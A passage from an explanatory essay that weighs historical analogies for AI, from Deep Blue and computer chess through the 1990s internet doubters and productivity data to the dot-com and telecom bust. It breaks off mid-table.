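McCarthy illustrated the last of these with an imaginary board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. He thought people would play almost as well on it as on a normal board, but the programs of 1997 could not search deeply because there would be far too many possible moves. The board is a good test of whether a program understands the game or only has enough computing power for one version of it. McCarthy wanted future tournaments to impose strict limits on computing, which would force programmers to find better ideas.

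Ensmenger largely agrees, and he offers a reason the better ideas lost. Search was easy to program and hard to break. It also got stronger automatically on each new computer, so researchers with more humanlike programs had to compete with rivals who could improve just by buying hardware. After the match, IBM dismantled Deep Blue and other chess projects lost their sponsors, which suggests that the machines had no obvious further uses.

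Still, the claim that chess methods led nowhere goes too far. BCS's *Chess engines and the evolution of AI systems* counts alpha–beta pruning and the backward-working method among the foundations of computer search. More importantly, tree search later helped a program master Go, which McCarthy and Ensmenger had both held up as beyond its reach. Go offers up to 361 moves in a position, and McCarthy said that splitting the board into parts was "absolutely necessary" to play it well. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined tree search with neural networks trained on human games and games against itself, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1. McCarthy was right that chess methods alone would not be enough for Go, but AlphaGo did not need a hand-written procedure for splitting the board.

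Ensmenger wrote that computer chess, unlike the fruit fly in genetics, had no "second act." It got one six years later, when DeepMind's AlphaZero used one architecture to beat the best existing programs at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, after learning each by self-play. AlphaZero was far more general than Deep Blue, though only by the standards of game programs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that it could not adapt to a variation of a game without further training.

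### What Hofstadter expected

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter considered whether a chess program would ever beat everyone. He guessed that one might, but that it would need general intelligence and would have moods as well. If you asked it for a game, it might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

Davis considered Hofstadter's claim thoroughly disproved, even though Kasparov had just won the 1996 match. But he thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, working out where the machine was weak and exploiting it, which Deep Blue could not do. Kasparov lost the rematch a year later despite this ability. Davis had allowed for that possibility, and his point that people who can abstract will cope better outside chess did not depend on who won.

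Hofstadter said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought," and added that one could play chess without thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings. Ensmenger presents the remark as a response to Deep Blue's victory, but his citation dates it to 1996, so Hofstadter had changed his mind before Kasparov lost the match. Later, in a profile by James Somers excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter granted that Deep Blue plays very good chess but asked, "so what?" In his view, nobody had learned from it how Kasparov understands a chessboard.

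By 2017 he was less comfortable. In Quartz's *Q&A* (2017) he still denied that existing AI was intelligent, and said that real situations, unlike chess games, don't come with a frame around them. He had always imagined machines slowly approaching human ability and levelling off just below it, but Deep Blue and AlphaGo made him wonder whether they would instead surpass it, as they had in chess.

Language models completed Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind about AI. In a 2023 interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he listed goals once thought unreachable that machines had since reached: beating Kasparov, then Go, translation and intelligible answers to difficult questions. He said his core beliefs were collapsing and he found the prospect terrifying. He did not know whether people had five years or twenty before machines eclipsed them.

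Hofstadter first took Deep Blue as evidence that chess was shallower than he had thought, and later as an early sign that machines would overtake people. The two judgements are compatible. When a machine masters one task, the natural explanation is that the task was easier than it looked. That explanation gets harder to believe as machines master more kinds of task, particularly if one system can do many of them.

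Deep Blue's narrowness shows the limits of one design. Other designs may not share them, so it is no evidence of a permanent limit on computers. Some sceptics drew far broader conclusions from Deep Blue than it could support. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* (1998) summarises an essay by the logician Selmer Bringsjord, who argued that computers would never match their creators intellectually.

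### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), drew almost the opposite lesson from the same history. In his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), he argued that general methods that can use more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human expertise. In chess, his first example, he says most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game and were dismayed when programs relying on massive search won. They complained that search was not a general strategy and was not how people played. Go followed the same course about twenty years later, and Sutton finds the pattern again in speech recognition and computer vision, where learning from large amounts of data produced most of the gains.

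McCarthy and Sutton broadly agree about what happened but disagree about which research was a waste of time. McCarthy thought the field should have kept working on humanlike shortcuts, while Sutton thinks such work helps at first and then hinders progress. Go is the best test of the two views, and the results there support Sutton's.

Deep Blue is an awkward example for him, since its engineers programmed many rules from chess books into it. AlphaZero fits much better, because it learned how to score positions without scoring rules written by people.

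Sutton's lesson is also compatible with Haigh's, because Sutton's is about methods and Haigh's is about what the finished machine could do. A general method can produce a narrow machine if people apply it to a narrow task, as they did with AlphaZero. The sceptics' reading of chess therefore doesn't settle what happens when people apply such a method to a much broader task, like predicting the next word in almost any text.

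### Chess as a by-product

Language models learn chess mostly as a side effect of learning to predict text, which includes chess books and records of games. In 2023 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher tested several OpenAI models against the chess program Stockfish at reduced strength, giving them the moves so far and asking for the next one. The best, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, played at an Elo rating of about 1750, which is better than an average club player, but it attempted an illegal move in roughly one game in six. GPT-4 did worse, although it was a stronger model in most other respects.

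In August 2025 Kaggle, a competition site owned by Google, held a knockout chess tournament for eight general-purpose models. The models received each position as text, could not consult a chess program, and forfeited the game if they failed to produce a legal move after several attempts. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, commented on the games and guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1200 and Grok 4 at about 800. In February 2026 Google reported that its Gemini 3 models led Kaggle's chess rankings, well ahead of the previous generation. Those rankings are based on games between language models, so they aren't comparable to human ratings. Carlsen based his guess on a handful of games, and models have since improved a great deal at other things, so none of these figures reliably indicates how well the newest models play.

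Even so, Deep Blue beat the world champion without being able to explain what checkmate was, while the models of 2025 could explain checkmate in dozens of languages but could still blunder into it. Hofstadter had imagined a program that would happily talk about poetry. Such programs now existed, but on Carlsen's estimate of their strength, Belle would have beaten them easily in 1983. The sceptics' conclusion therefore holds up very well for chess, since a machine can have great chess skill without general ability, and fairly broad ability without much chess skill.

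That conclusion is harder to apply to current AI. Deep Blue's success was little evidence of other abilities because engineers had built the whole machine for chess. That reason does not apply when a system does well at a task nobody prepared it for. It partly applies when companies train their models intensively on mathematics or coding and then report high scores in those subjects. To judge such a score, one would want to know how much work went into that task and whether the skill survives a small change to it. McCarthy's wide chessboard and Haigh's altered puzzles both test whether a skill survives such a change.

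Canaan and colleagues go further and argue that no game can fairly test whether an AI has human-level intelligence, because people and machines differ too much in how they perceive, how fast they act and what they already know. This seems right if a game is supposed to settle the question by itself. But if no comparison could count as evidence, then a machine's failures wouldn't count either, and few sceptics would want to stop using those failures as evidence.

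### What happened to the players

After 1997, many predicted that people would lose interest in chess. Kasparov had the idea of letting people and computers play as partners instead (Kasparov 2010). He tried it in 1998 against Veselin Topalov, each with a computer, and they drew 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. Much of his advantage disappeared when both players had a machine to calculate for them.

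The most famous result came from a "freestyle" tournament on the website Playchess in 2005, which allowed any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with strong machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, rated about 1700 and 1400, won with three ordinary computers. They were good at deciding which program to consult on each position and how far to trust it. People have cited their win ever since as evidence that workers who cooperate well with AI will stay ahead of AI alone.

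The success of human-computer teams is weak evidence for that, because their advantage did not last. The human contribution probably became negligible sometime in the 2010s, though nobody can say exactly when. As the programs got stronger, a person who overruled one was increasingly likely to be wrong. In correspondence chess, where the rules allow computer help, nearly all games between leading players now end in draws. This record suggests that the partnership helped for perhaps ten or fifteen years after Deep Blue. A period of that length is useful to someone near the end of a career but short for someone starting one.

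Meanwhile, chess between people has flourished. Chess.com, the largest playing site, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, though many of those accounts are surely inactive. Players have also improved. Bobby Fischer's 1958 record as the youngest grandmaster stood until 1991, and by Kasparov's count it had been broken twenty more times by 2010. He attributes this partly to databases and to strong programs that children can practise against at home. He rejects the popular comparison between chess and running races, which survived the invention of the car, because cars don't help anybody run faster.

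Some writers treat computer chess as a preview of office work. *The Sore Loser and the Supercomputer*, in strategy+business, describes Kasparov as a well-paid knowledge worker who faced replacement by a smart machine. But nobody replaced him, because organisers and spectators were paying for a contest between people, and he remained the world's top-ranked player almost continuously until 2005. Tournament rules ban computer help to protect that contest, whereas a company that wants its accounts done has no such reason to exclude machines.

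Chess trainers and analysts had more ordinary jobs than the players, who hired them for the quality of their advice. Kasparov writes that young players no longer depend on a professional trainer for strong opposition, and that countries with few coaches can produce prodigies. Leading players still employ human assistants, but those assistants now do much of their work with a chess program. Learning about paid work from chess would require studying how the number and pay of trainers and analysts changed, which the famous matches don't show.

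## The view that today's doubters repeat the mistake of the internet's doubters

Supporters of AI often answer sceptics by pointing to the 1990s, when able, well-informed people said the internet was overrated or about to fail, and were wrong. AI's doubters are also able and well informed, and they sound much the same, so supporters argue that these doubters will probably be wrong too.

Ruben Hassid, who sells AI workshops to companies, makes this case almost entirely through quotations in *AI will fail*. He lists more than forty dismissals of new technology, going back to Socrates's worries about writing, and follows them with remarks about AI by the linguist Noam Chomsky, the writer Ted Chiang, the economist Daron Acemoglu and an analyst at Goldman Sachs. Megan McArdle was more careful in her Washington Post column in August 2025. She compared current doubts about AI to an old line about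 the internet and the fax machine, in a passage quoted in *A famous economist once remarked* (Althouse, 2025). The column's headline called it a smart bet that productivity gains would follow.

### What Stoll, Metcalfe and Krugman predicted

The astronomer Clifford Stoll had been online for two decades when Newsweek published his column "The Internet? Bah!" on February 27, 1995. Elon University's collection of old predictions quotes his claim that "no online database will replace your daily newspaper". He also denied that a CD-ROM could replace a competent teacher or that a network could change how government works. In the rest of the column, reprinted in The Next Web's *Newsweek in 1995* (2010), Stoll asked why his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month, and complained that there was no trustworthy way to send money online. He had spent 15 minutes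 looking for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar and found, among other things, a computer game that didn't work.

Robert Metcalfe, who developed the Ethernet system for linking computers, predicted in the trade paper InfoWorld on December 4, 1995, that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". He gave eleven reasons, by Elon University's count, including that demand would overload its capacity. He also thought that flat-rate pricing could never pay for new equipment, and that investors would stop covering the losses when they saw the accounts in January.

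Metcalfe judged his prediction by whether the internet suffered a "gigalapse", a single outage in which users lost a billion hours of service. In the worst outage of 1996, at the provider AOL, they lost 118 million. So in April 1997 he ate the column with a spoon in front of about 1,000 people at a web conference. In *Eating My Collapse Column*, Metcalfe (1997) apologised but said he stood by his story, because large outages still happened and internet providers still didn't cooperate enough to prevent them.

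The third prediction comes from the economist Paul Krugman, who later won the Nobel prize. Supporters of the internet often cited "Metcalfe's law", named after the same Metcalfe, which says that the number of possible connections in a network grows with the square of the number of users. Ten users can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Krugman (1998) replied in *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* that the internet's growth would "slow drastically" because most people have nothing to say to each other. By 2005 or so, he wrote, it would be clear that the internet's impact on the economy had been no greater than the fax machine's.

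People usually quote Stoll, Metcalfe and Krugman together, but their predictions have little in common. Stoll doubted the internet was much use, while Metcalfe thought demand for it was so strong that it would break. Krugman predicted both how far the internet would spread and how it would affect the economy, and the second prediction is much harder to check.

Stoll described the internet of 1995 fairly accurately, but he wrongly treated its faults as permanent, even though companies could make a great deal of money by fixing search and payments. In 2010 he cheerfully admitted that he had been wrong and said he had been trying to "speak against the tide" of claims that the internet would solve everyone's problems. Some of his pessimism proved justified. Axios (2017) argued that he deserves an apology because he had warned about harassment and anonymous threats.

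### The doubters nobody quotes

Hassid's list includes no one who doubted the Segway, a two-wheeled electric scooter. When the inventor Dean Kamen unveiled it in 2001, he said it would be to the car what the car had been to the horse and buggy. The company sold about 140,000 of them before it stopped production in 2020. Critics of the supersonic airliner Concorde said that its noise and fuel costs would ruin it. Its makers had hoped to sell hundreds, but only 14 entered airline service, and the last one retired in 2003. The people who made these correct predictions got no lasting fame for them, because doubters' predictions are funny only when they turn out to be wrong.

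A long list of failed dismissals shows that people often doubt technologies that go on to succeed. The argument about AI depends on what share of doubted technologies succeed, which nobody can work out from a list of successes.

Krugman's 1998 article contains some evidence on how often doubters are right. In 1967 the futurist Herman Kahn listed 100 innovations that he thought "very likely" by 2000. By Krugman's count, only about a third had arrived. The missing ones included undersea cities, radically new sources of power and housecleaning robots. Someone who had dismissed every item would have been right about twice as often as wrong. But the count is rough, and Krugman made it while arguing that technology had disappointed people. Some items were also merely late, since robot vacuum cleaners became popular soon after 2000.

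Kahn's record partly supports optimism about AI. His forecasts that came true were mainly about information processing, including home computers, searchable databases and pocket phones. Anyone who groups AI with these, rather than with failed forecasts such as undersea cities, can fairly expect better odds than Kahn's overall rate of one in three.

### Similar complaints, different causes

Stoll called the internet a wasteland of unfiltered data, and critics say that chatbots make things up. By Bartha's test, the similarity between these complaints gives little reason to think the chatbot critics are wrong, unless whatever made Stoll wrong about the internet also applies to AI.

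Hassid answers complaints about AI's errors by saying that early versions of a technology are always embarrassing, and he gives the buffering wheel on online video as an example. Video stopped buffering mostly because connections got faster, and engineers already knew how to make them faster. The comparison is good if AI's errors also decrease as companies add more of something they can buy, but not if the errors come from the basic design of the systems. Language models have improved so much since 2023 that the essays by Chomsky and Chiang on his list describe systems that hardly anyone still uses, which supports Hassid on this point.

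Acemoglu, by contrast, doubts that AI will raise productivity much. In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), he estimated that over ten years it would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66%. He could be right even if AI systems become very popular and quite reliable. Hassid answers Krugman's fax line by pointing out that about 5.5 billion people are now online, but the number of users doesn't show how much a technology raises productivity.

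### Krugman's reply

Krugman's critics have quoted the fax line at him for years. In 2013 they used it against his doubts about Bitcoin. He told Business Insider, in *Paul Krugman Responds To All The People Throwing Around His Old Internet Quote*, that the line came from a playful magazine piece written as if in 2098, and that Bitcoin raised questions about money, on which he did claim some expertise. Snopes checked that piece and didn't find the line, which came from the 1998 article, where Krugman had offered it as a forecast. He then said he had confused the two pieces and had got it wrong.

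In 2023 Krugman wrote that AI's economic effects would probably take longer than many people expected, and readers again sent him his old line about the internet. This time he answered at length. He conceded that he had obviously been wrong about the internet's growth petering out, but he concluded from the economic numbers that "the skeptics have won the argument, hands down".

His main evidence was growth over 25-year periods in two official US measures, total factor productivity and labour productivity (output per hour worked). A fundamental innovation should raise both for a long time, but he found no great boom after the rise of the internet.

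Krugman considers two objections. The first is that the internet did do great things, but something else, such as falling productivity in construction, cancelled them out. He treats this as an excuse, and it is hard to test. The second is that official figures miss many benefits, such as the concerts he enjoys on YouTube. He agrees, but points out that they always have. They never directly included the fall in infant mortality that came with better sanitation, or the cleaner air after 1970, and he doubts that the uncounted gains are bigger now.

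He then compared the internet with the washing machine. Around 1920 only about one in five US households had one, and by 1970 almost everyone had one or could use one. He asked whether his readers were sure that this change had mattered less than broadband. He argued that most of what people buy is still physical goods or in-person services, and that the internet has not drastically changed either.

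### The internet in the productivity figures

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes both of Krugman's measures. The figures here come from its *Figure 2. Contributions to labor productivity growth* and cover private businesses outside farming. BLS calls total factor productivity "multifactor" productivity.

| Period | Labour productivity, growth per year | Multifactor productivity, growth per year |
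|---|---|---|
| 1948–60 | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| 1960–73 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 1973–81 | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| 1981–97 | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 1997–2005 | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| 2005–18 | 1.4% | 0.4% |

Growth in output per hour nearly doubled while American businesses were going online, then fell below its earlier rate. In the same 1998 article, Krugman predicted that productivity would "drop sharply this year", but BLS's *Figure 1. Labor productivity growth* shows growth rising from 1.9% in 1997 to 3.1% in 1998. He has admitted this mistake too, and Econlib (2014) quotes him saying that he was wrong to be sceptical about a coming productivity boom.

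The boom's eight years of growth at 3.3% instead of 1.7% left output per hour about 13% higher than it would otherwise have been. Cheaper computers and better software must account for much of that gain, and their effect can't be separated from the internet's in these figures. But even if the internet contributed only a fifth of the gain, fax machines would be hard-pressed to match it, so Krugman's comparison probably fails on the measure he chose.

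His claim about the longer period is better supported. Averaged over the periods in the table, labour productivity grew by 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973, 1.5% from 1973 to 1997 and 2.1% from 1997 to 2018. Multifactor productivity grew by 1.9%, 0.5% and 0.9% a year over the same periods. Growth in the internet years was faster than in the two decades before them, but much slower than in the years after the Second World War. "Hands down" is too strong, but anyone in 1999 who expected a lasting return to postwar growth was wrong.

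The timing of productivity growth also does not fit well with the view that wide use proves a large economic effect. Gordon and Sayed (2024) put growth in output per hour at 1.1% a year from 2010 to 2019, the slowest of any decade in recorded US history. Most Americans acquired a smartphone in that decade. By contrast, in an older official series, BLS's *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth in the nonfarm business* sector, growth rose from 2.5% in 1995–2000 to 3.0% in 2000–05, even though internet shares collapsed during the second period.

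Acemoglu's estimate for AI looks low against this record. After the eight boom years, multifactor productivity was about 8% higher than it would have been at its earlier growth rate. That gain is about twelve times the most he expects from AI in a decade. Even if information technology caused only a quarter of it, AI would have to matter much less than the computers and networks of the 1990s did for his estimate to be right.

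### Electric motors and slow returns

A person can believe that AI will matter enormously and still expect little effect on productivity statistics for years. Economists have held this view about computers since at least 1990. In 1987, Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David drew on the history of the electric motor to answer him in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990).

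Thomas Edison opened a power station on Pearl Street in New York in 1882. By 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, and it took about another twenty years for them to provide half. Manufacturing productivity then rose sharply in the 1920s. The delay came from how factories worked:

1. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, and the whole system turned even when only a few of them were in use.
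2. Many owners first put a large electric motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel and changed little else.
3. Later, engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and put up lighter buildings on a single floor.

Most of the benefit came from the third step, which often required a new factory. An owner whose old building still worked had good reason to wait, and few engineers or managers yet knew how to design the new kind. David attributed roughly half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to these separate motors.

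Krugman applied the same reasoning to AI. He argued that owning a technology does little good until people work out how to use it, in a column quoted in *Nobel laureate Paul Krugman dampens expectations over A.I. like ChatGPT* (Taylor, 2023). He guessed that ChatGPT and its successors would be an economic story for the 2030s. He has since become more definite that AI will last. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) calls it "certainly not a passing fad" but warns that the productivity boom from information technology petered out disappointingly early.

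The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this position in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building useful products, and the slower process of people adopting those products and organisations adapting to them. A new model can come out every few months, but a hospital still has to retrain its staff, settle who is responsible for mistakes and satisfy its regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects to take decades.

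Some current evidence fits David's history. In *Talking With Azeem Azhar* (Krugman, 2026), the technology analyst Azeem Azhar says he talked to about 30 finance businesses in New York. All of them planned to spend more on AI the following year, but none could point to an improvement of even a tenth of a percentage point from what it had spent so far. A factory owner with a new motor and old shafts might have said the same, but so might the buyer of a machine that never pays for itself, and David's history offers no way to distinguish the two cases in advance. Some technologies are also superseded before they can deliver their full benefits. EconoFact gives the example of canals, which railways made redundant.

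### How quickly AI is spreading

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed US adults aged 18 to 64 since August 2024. In their quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), the share who use generative AI rose from 44.6% at the start to 54.5% a year later and 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. That is about ten percentage points a year, with little sign of slowing.

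In November 2025 the same economists compared their figures with older surveys of computer and internet use.

| Technology | Counting from | Time since then | Share of US adults using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM's first PC, 1981 | 3 years | About 20% |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | 3 years | About 30% |
| Generative AI | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | Just under 3 years | About 55% |

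Generative AI's lead in adoption is smaller at work. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* puts generative AI level with personal computers in the 1980s on workplace adoption.

ChatGPT gained users faster than the early internet did. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. The internet had 16 million users in 1995 and took about ten years to reach a billion.

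These comparisons make AI's spread look more impressive than it is, because each technology in the table could use infrastructure that the earlier ones had put in place. The most basic version of IBM's first PC cost $1,565, more than $5,000 in today's money, and few homes had anything like it. The internet could spread to homes that already had a computer and a telephone line, though people still had to buy a modem and pay for a subscription. By the time ChatGPT appeared, about five billion people were online, and anyone with a phone or a laptop could try it free in a minute or two.

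AI has still spread fast, because phones and networks remove the delay in getting the tool. They don't remove the delay in David's history, which came after the owners had bought their motors. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related objection to the survey comparison. Someone who had paid thousands of dollars for a computer probably used it a lot, while the AI survey counts anyone who uses a chatbot at all. They argue that, measured by hours of use, AI might well have spread more slowly than the PC.

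Reported AI use is lower among firms than among people. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites Census Bureau data showing that about 18% of US firms used AI at the end of 2025, when about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. By the summer of 2026, the Census figure had risen to about 22%. The gap was wider in earlier surveys, at 35% to 40% of workers and 5% to 7% of firms. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, attribute most of that gap to differences in the survey questions. The Census Bureau also changed its method in late 2025, so its older and newer figures aren't directly comparable.

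The best evidence on how deeply people use AI comes from a survey that asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their tasks they regularly did with it. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) calls the result "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI on the job. But fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them, and no task is done with AI by more than 70%. In some occupations nearly everyone uses AI, but they use it for different tasks. This suggests that workers are experimenting on their own more than employers are redesigning jobs.

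The same survey gives some support to people who expect faster change. Workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, so AI should take on a larger share of work as more people gain experience with it. Revenue growth also supports this view. Azhar estimates that businesses and consumers were spending $150 billion a year on AI by the end of May 2026, and says this revenue has grown much faster than mobile or internet revenue did.

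Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025). They argued that people don't wait for their institutions, and that professionals were already using chatbots at work, with or without approval. Another reply is that AI might do some of the reorganising. An AI system can write software, draft new procedures and answer staff questions about them, whereas an electric motor couldn't help design the factory around it. If AI could take over a whole job, the firm might not need to redesign the work, just as it doesn't when it hires a new person.

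This is the best reason to expect AI to spread faster than the electric motor did, but it applies more to some workplaces than to others. Based on the tasks that medical secretaries and administrative assistants do, researchers had predicted that 61% of them would use AI, but under 17% do. The St. Louis Fed's researchers link low use in such jobs to sensitive records, and better software won't by itself change who may see a patient's file.

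## The view that a real technology can still end in a bust

In August 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and also that it was the most important thing to happen in a very long time, according to Smith (2025), in *Everyone’s wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop*. People who hold both views usually cite the internet, and their argument runs:

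1. The internet changed how people work, shop and communicate, much as its supporters had predicted.
2. Most people who bought internet shares at 1999 prices and held on to them still lost money, or waited more than a decade to get it back.
3. So the importance of a technology does not show that the companies behind it are worth their share prices, or that the equipment they are building will pay for itself.

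The argument removes one popular reason for thinking AI shares can't fall, though it isn't a prediction that they will. A company's share price depends on the profits investors expect it to make, and a technology can be enormously useful without producing those profits. If many companies offer much the same service, competition pushes prices down and customers keep most of the benefit. EconoFact calls this a "profitability bust", in which the wider economy gains from the technology but the companies that invested in it don't earn enough to justify what they spent.

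The Nasdaq's fall from 5,049 to 1,114 hurt even investors who had bought before the steep rise of 1999. The index ended 1998 at about 2,193, so someone who bought then was down by about half at the low point. Someone who bought at the end of 1999 had only roughly broken even by December 2013, before allowing for inflation.

Cisco, which makes the routers and switches that direct internet traffic, is a better test than the start-ups because it had a real product and large profits, and it survived. It was worth more than $500 billion in March 2000 and about $60 billion by October 2002, according to Fortune (2026). Its shares had closed as high as $80.06 and, according to Sherwood News, did not reach that price again until December 2025. By then Cisco's annual sales had tripled, from about $19 billion to about $57 billion. Buyers at the peak were right that the internet would need much more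 of Cisco's equipment, but they had to wait more than 25 years to get their money back, excluding dividends, and by then inflation had cut its value by about half. Vlastelica and Reinicke (2025), in *Cisco Shares Finally Top Dot-Com Record After More Than 25 Years*, credit the recovery largely to a surge in spending on AI.

### From cheap money to bankruptcy

The telecom side of the boom began with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which let American phone companies into one another's markets. Many new firms set out to build their own networks. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the boom from 1997 and argue that only changes in technology and regulation can make sense of it. Telecom employment grew 36% between January 1996 and March 2001 (Carbone, 2006, *Cutting the cord*).

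Money was cheap because interest rates fell in 1998 and high share prices let companies raise large sums by selling small stakes. More than 2,200 dot-com companies sold shares to the public between 1996 and 2001, according to Streitfeld in *Why the AI boom is different to the dot-com boom*. Many had no profits to value, so investors looked at website traffic instead.

When investors valued dot-com companies by their number of visitors, the companies had an incentive to attract visitors even at a loss. If each regular visitor added $500 to a company's value and cost $50 in advertising to attract, the advertising would raise the company's value even if the company lost money on everything the new visitor bought. Pets.com, which sold pet food online, lasted 268 days as a listed company.

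Much of the money that start-ups raised went to other companies in the boom. The start-ups bought advertising from other websites and equipment from firms like Cisco, whose rising sales then looked like proof that the internet economy was thriving. Some companies faked their sales. Homestore.com, a property-listings site worth $6 billion, overpaid its suppliers, who spent the extra on advertising with two media companies, which then placed advertisements with Homestore. Homestore was paying for its own revenue, and prosecutors charged eleven of its executives with fraud.

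Telecom companies needed far more money than websites did, and they borrowed much of it. Lenders expect regular payments, but a new cable earns nothing until customers start using it. When a company disappoints its shareholders, its shares lose value, but when it can't pay its lenders, it may have to file for bankruptcy.

Equipment makers lent money too, a practice called vendor financing. A manufacturer might lend a new phone company $100 million, which the phone company spends on the manufacturer's own equipment. The manufacturer then reports $100 million of sales, and its growth impresses investors, although the only money it has received is what it lent. The phone company repays the loan if it finds enough customers, but if it fails, the manufacturer loses both the loan and a customer.

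In March 2000 Lucent, then the world's largest telecom equipment maker, had committed $7.2 billion to customer financing, about 19% of a year's sales, according to the magazine CFO. Its rival Nortel had commitments of $4.1 billion at the end of that year, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. Nortel had extended $150 million in credit to NETtel, which filed for bankruptcy in October. The highest bid for NETtel's assets was $21.4 million. Euromoney remarked that some of the boom's most reckless lenders were industrial companies rather than banks.

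Chi Onwurah, now a British member of parliament, was an engineer at one of these equipment makers. In *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble*, she recalls that the company often lent customers the money to buy its equipment. Its presentation to investors showed the Sierra Nevada mountains and advised them that the thing to do in a gold rush was to sell shovels. But the customers it lent to had not made any profit, and the company went under with them.

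The US central bank raised its main interest rate from about 4.7% in early 1999 to 6.5% by May 2000. Borrowing became more expensive and safe bonds became more attractive. Dot-coms that had relied on selling new shares could no longer do so, so they cut their advertising and equipment orders, which reduced the revenue of other companies in the boom. Lenders refused telecom companies the new loans they had counted on. Onwurah says the first big sign of trouble at her company came in 2001, when American Express suspended its credit cards, some months before the company filed for bankruptcy.

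Global Crossing, which owned undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom, which had admitted misstating its accounts by billions, followed in July with about $41 billion of debt, in what was then the largest US bankruptcy. Lucent survived, though *The rise and demise of Lucent Technologies* (Lazonick and March, 2010) describes it as on the brink of bankruptcy between 2001 and 2003. Its revenue fell from $38.3 billion in 1999 to $8.8 billion in 2006, partly because it had spun off several divisions. Streitfeld puts the loss of share value across the economy at more than $5 trillion and says unemployment rose from 4% to 6%.

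### Doubling every 100 days

Telecom companies justified building fiber networks by claiming that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. The US Commerce Department reported this figure in 1998, and executives, analysts and journalists repeated it for years. In *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a September 2002 Wall Street Journal article, Dreazen traced the claim to UUNET, a WorldCom subsidiary that ran one of the largest internet backbones. People familiar with the matter told him that UUNET routinely counted the capacity of its cables as traffic. WorldCom denied deliberately misleading anyone and insisted that the figure had referred to capacity.

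Traffic that doubles every 100 days doubles 3.65 times a year, which multiplies it by 2<sup>3.65</sup>, or about 12.5. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, found that actual annual growth was closer to a factor of 2. The table shows how much forecasts based on the two rates differ.

| Years | Growth if traffic doubles every 100 days | Growth if traffic doubles every year | Ratio between them |
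|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5-fold | 2-fold | 6 |
| 2 | 158-fold | 4-fold | 39 |
| 3 | 1,980-fold | 8-fold | About 250 |

A little arithmetic was enough to check the popular claim that Internet traffic was doubling every three months. At the end of 1994 the NSFNET backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month. Doubling every three months for six years would have multiplied that by nearly 17 million. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) calculate in *Growth of the Internet* that each of 150 million American users would then have been receiving about 5 megabits per second, day and night. According to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*, most users at the time had modems that ran at 28 kilobits per second at best, and they typically used them for less than an hour a day.

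The claim had been roughly true in 1995 and 1996. By Coffman and Odlyzko's estimates, US backbone traffic rose from 16 terabytes in December 1994 to about 1,500 in December 1996, as browsers brought the public online. Growth then fell back to about its early-1990s rate, but executives kept quoting the rate from those two years.

Odlyzko's figures are rough. Most internet providers kept their traffic secret, and he uses "doubling" for any growth between 70% and 150% a year. The consulting firm RHK thought traffic was growing by 200% a year, which means it tripled annually. But even at that rate, traffic would grow only 27-fold in three years, compared with the nearly 2,000-fold increase that the popular claim implied.

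### How growing demand left so much cable unused

The cables stayed empty even though internet traffic was doubling every year, partly because the internet was only a small part of what long-distance networks carried. Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* breaks down US long-distance bandwidth at the end of 1997. The last column below projects his growth rates forward, with the whole network in 1997 set to 100.

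| Use | Size, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Projected size, end of 2001 |
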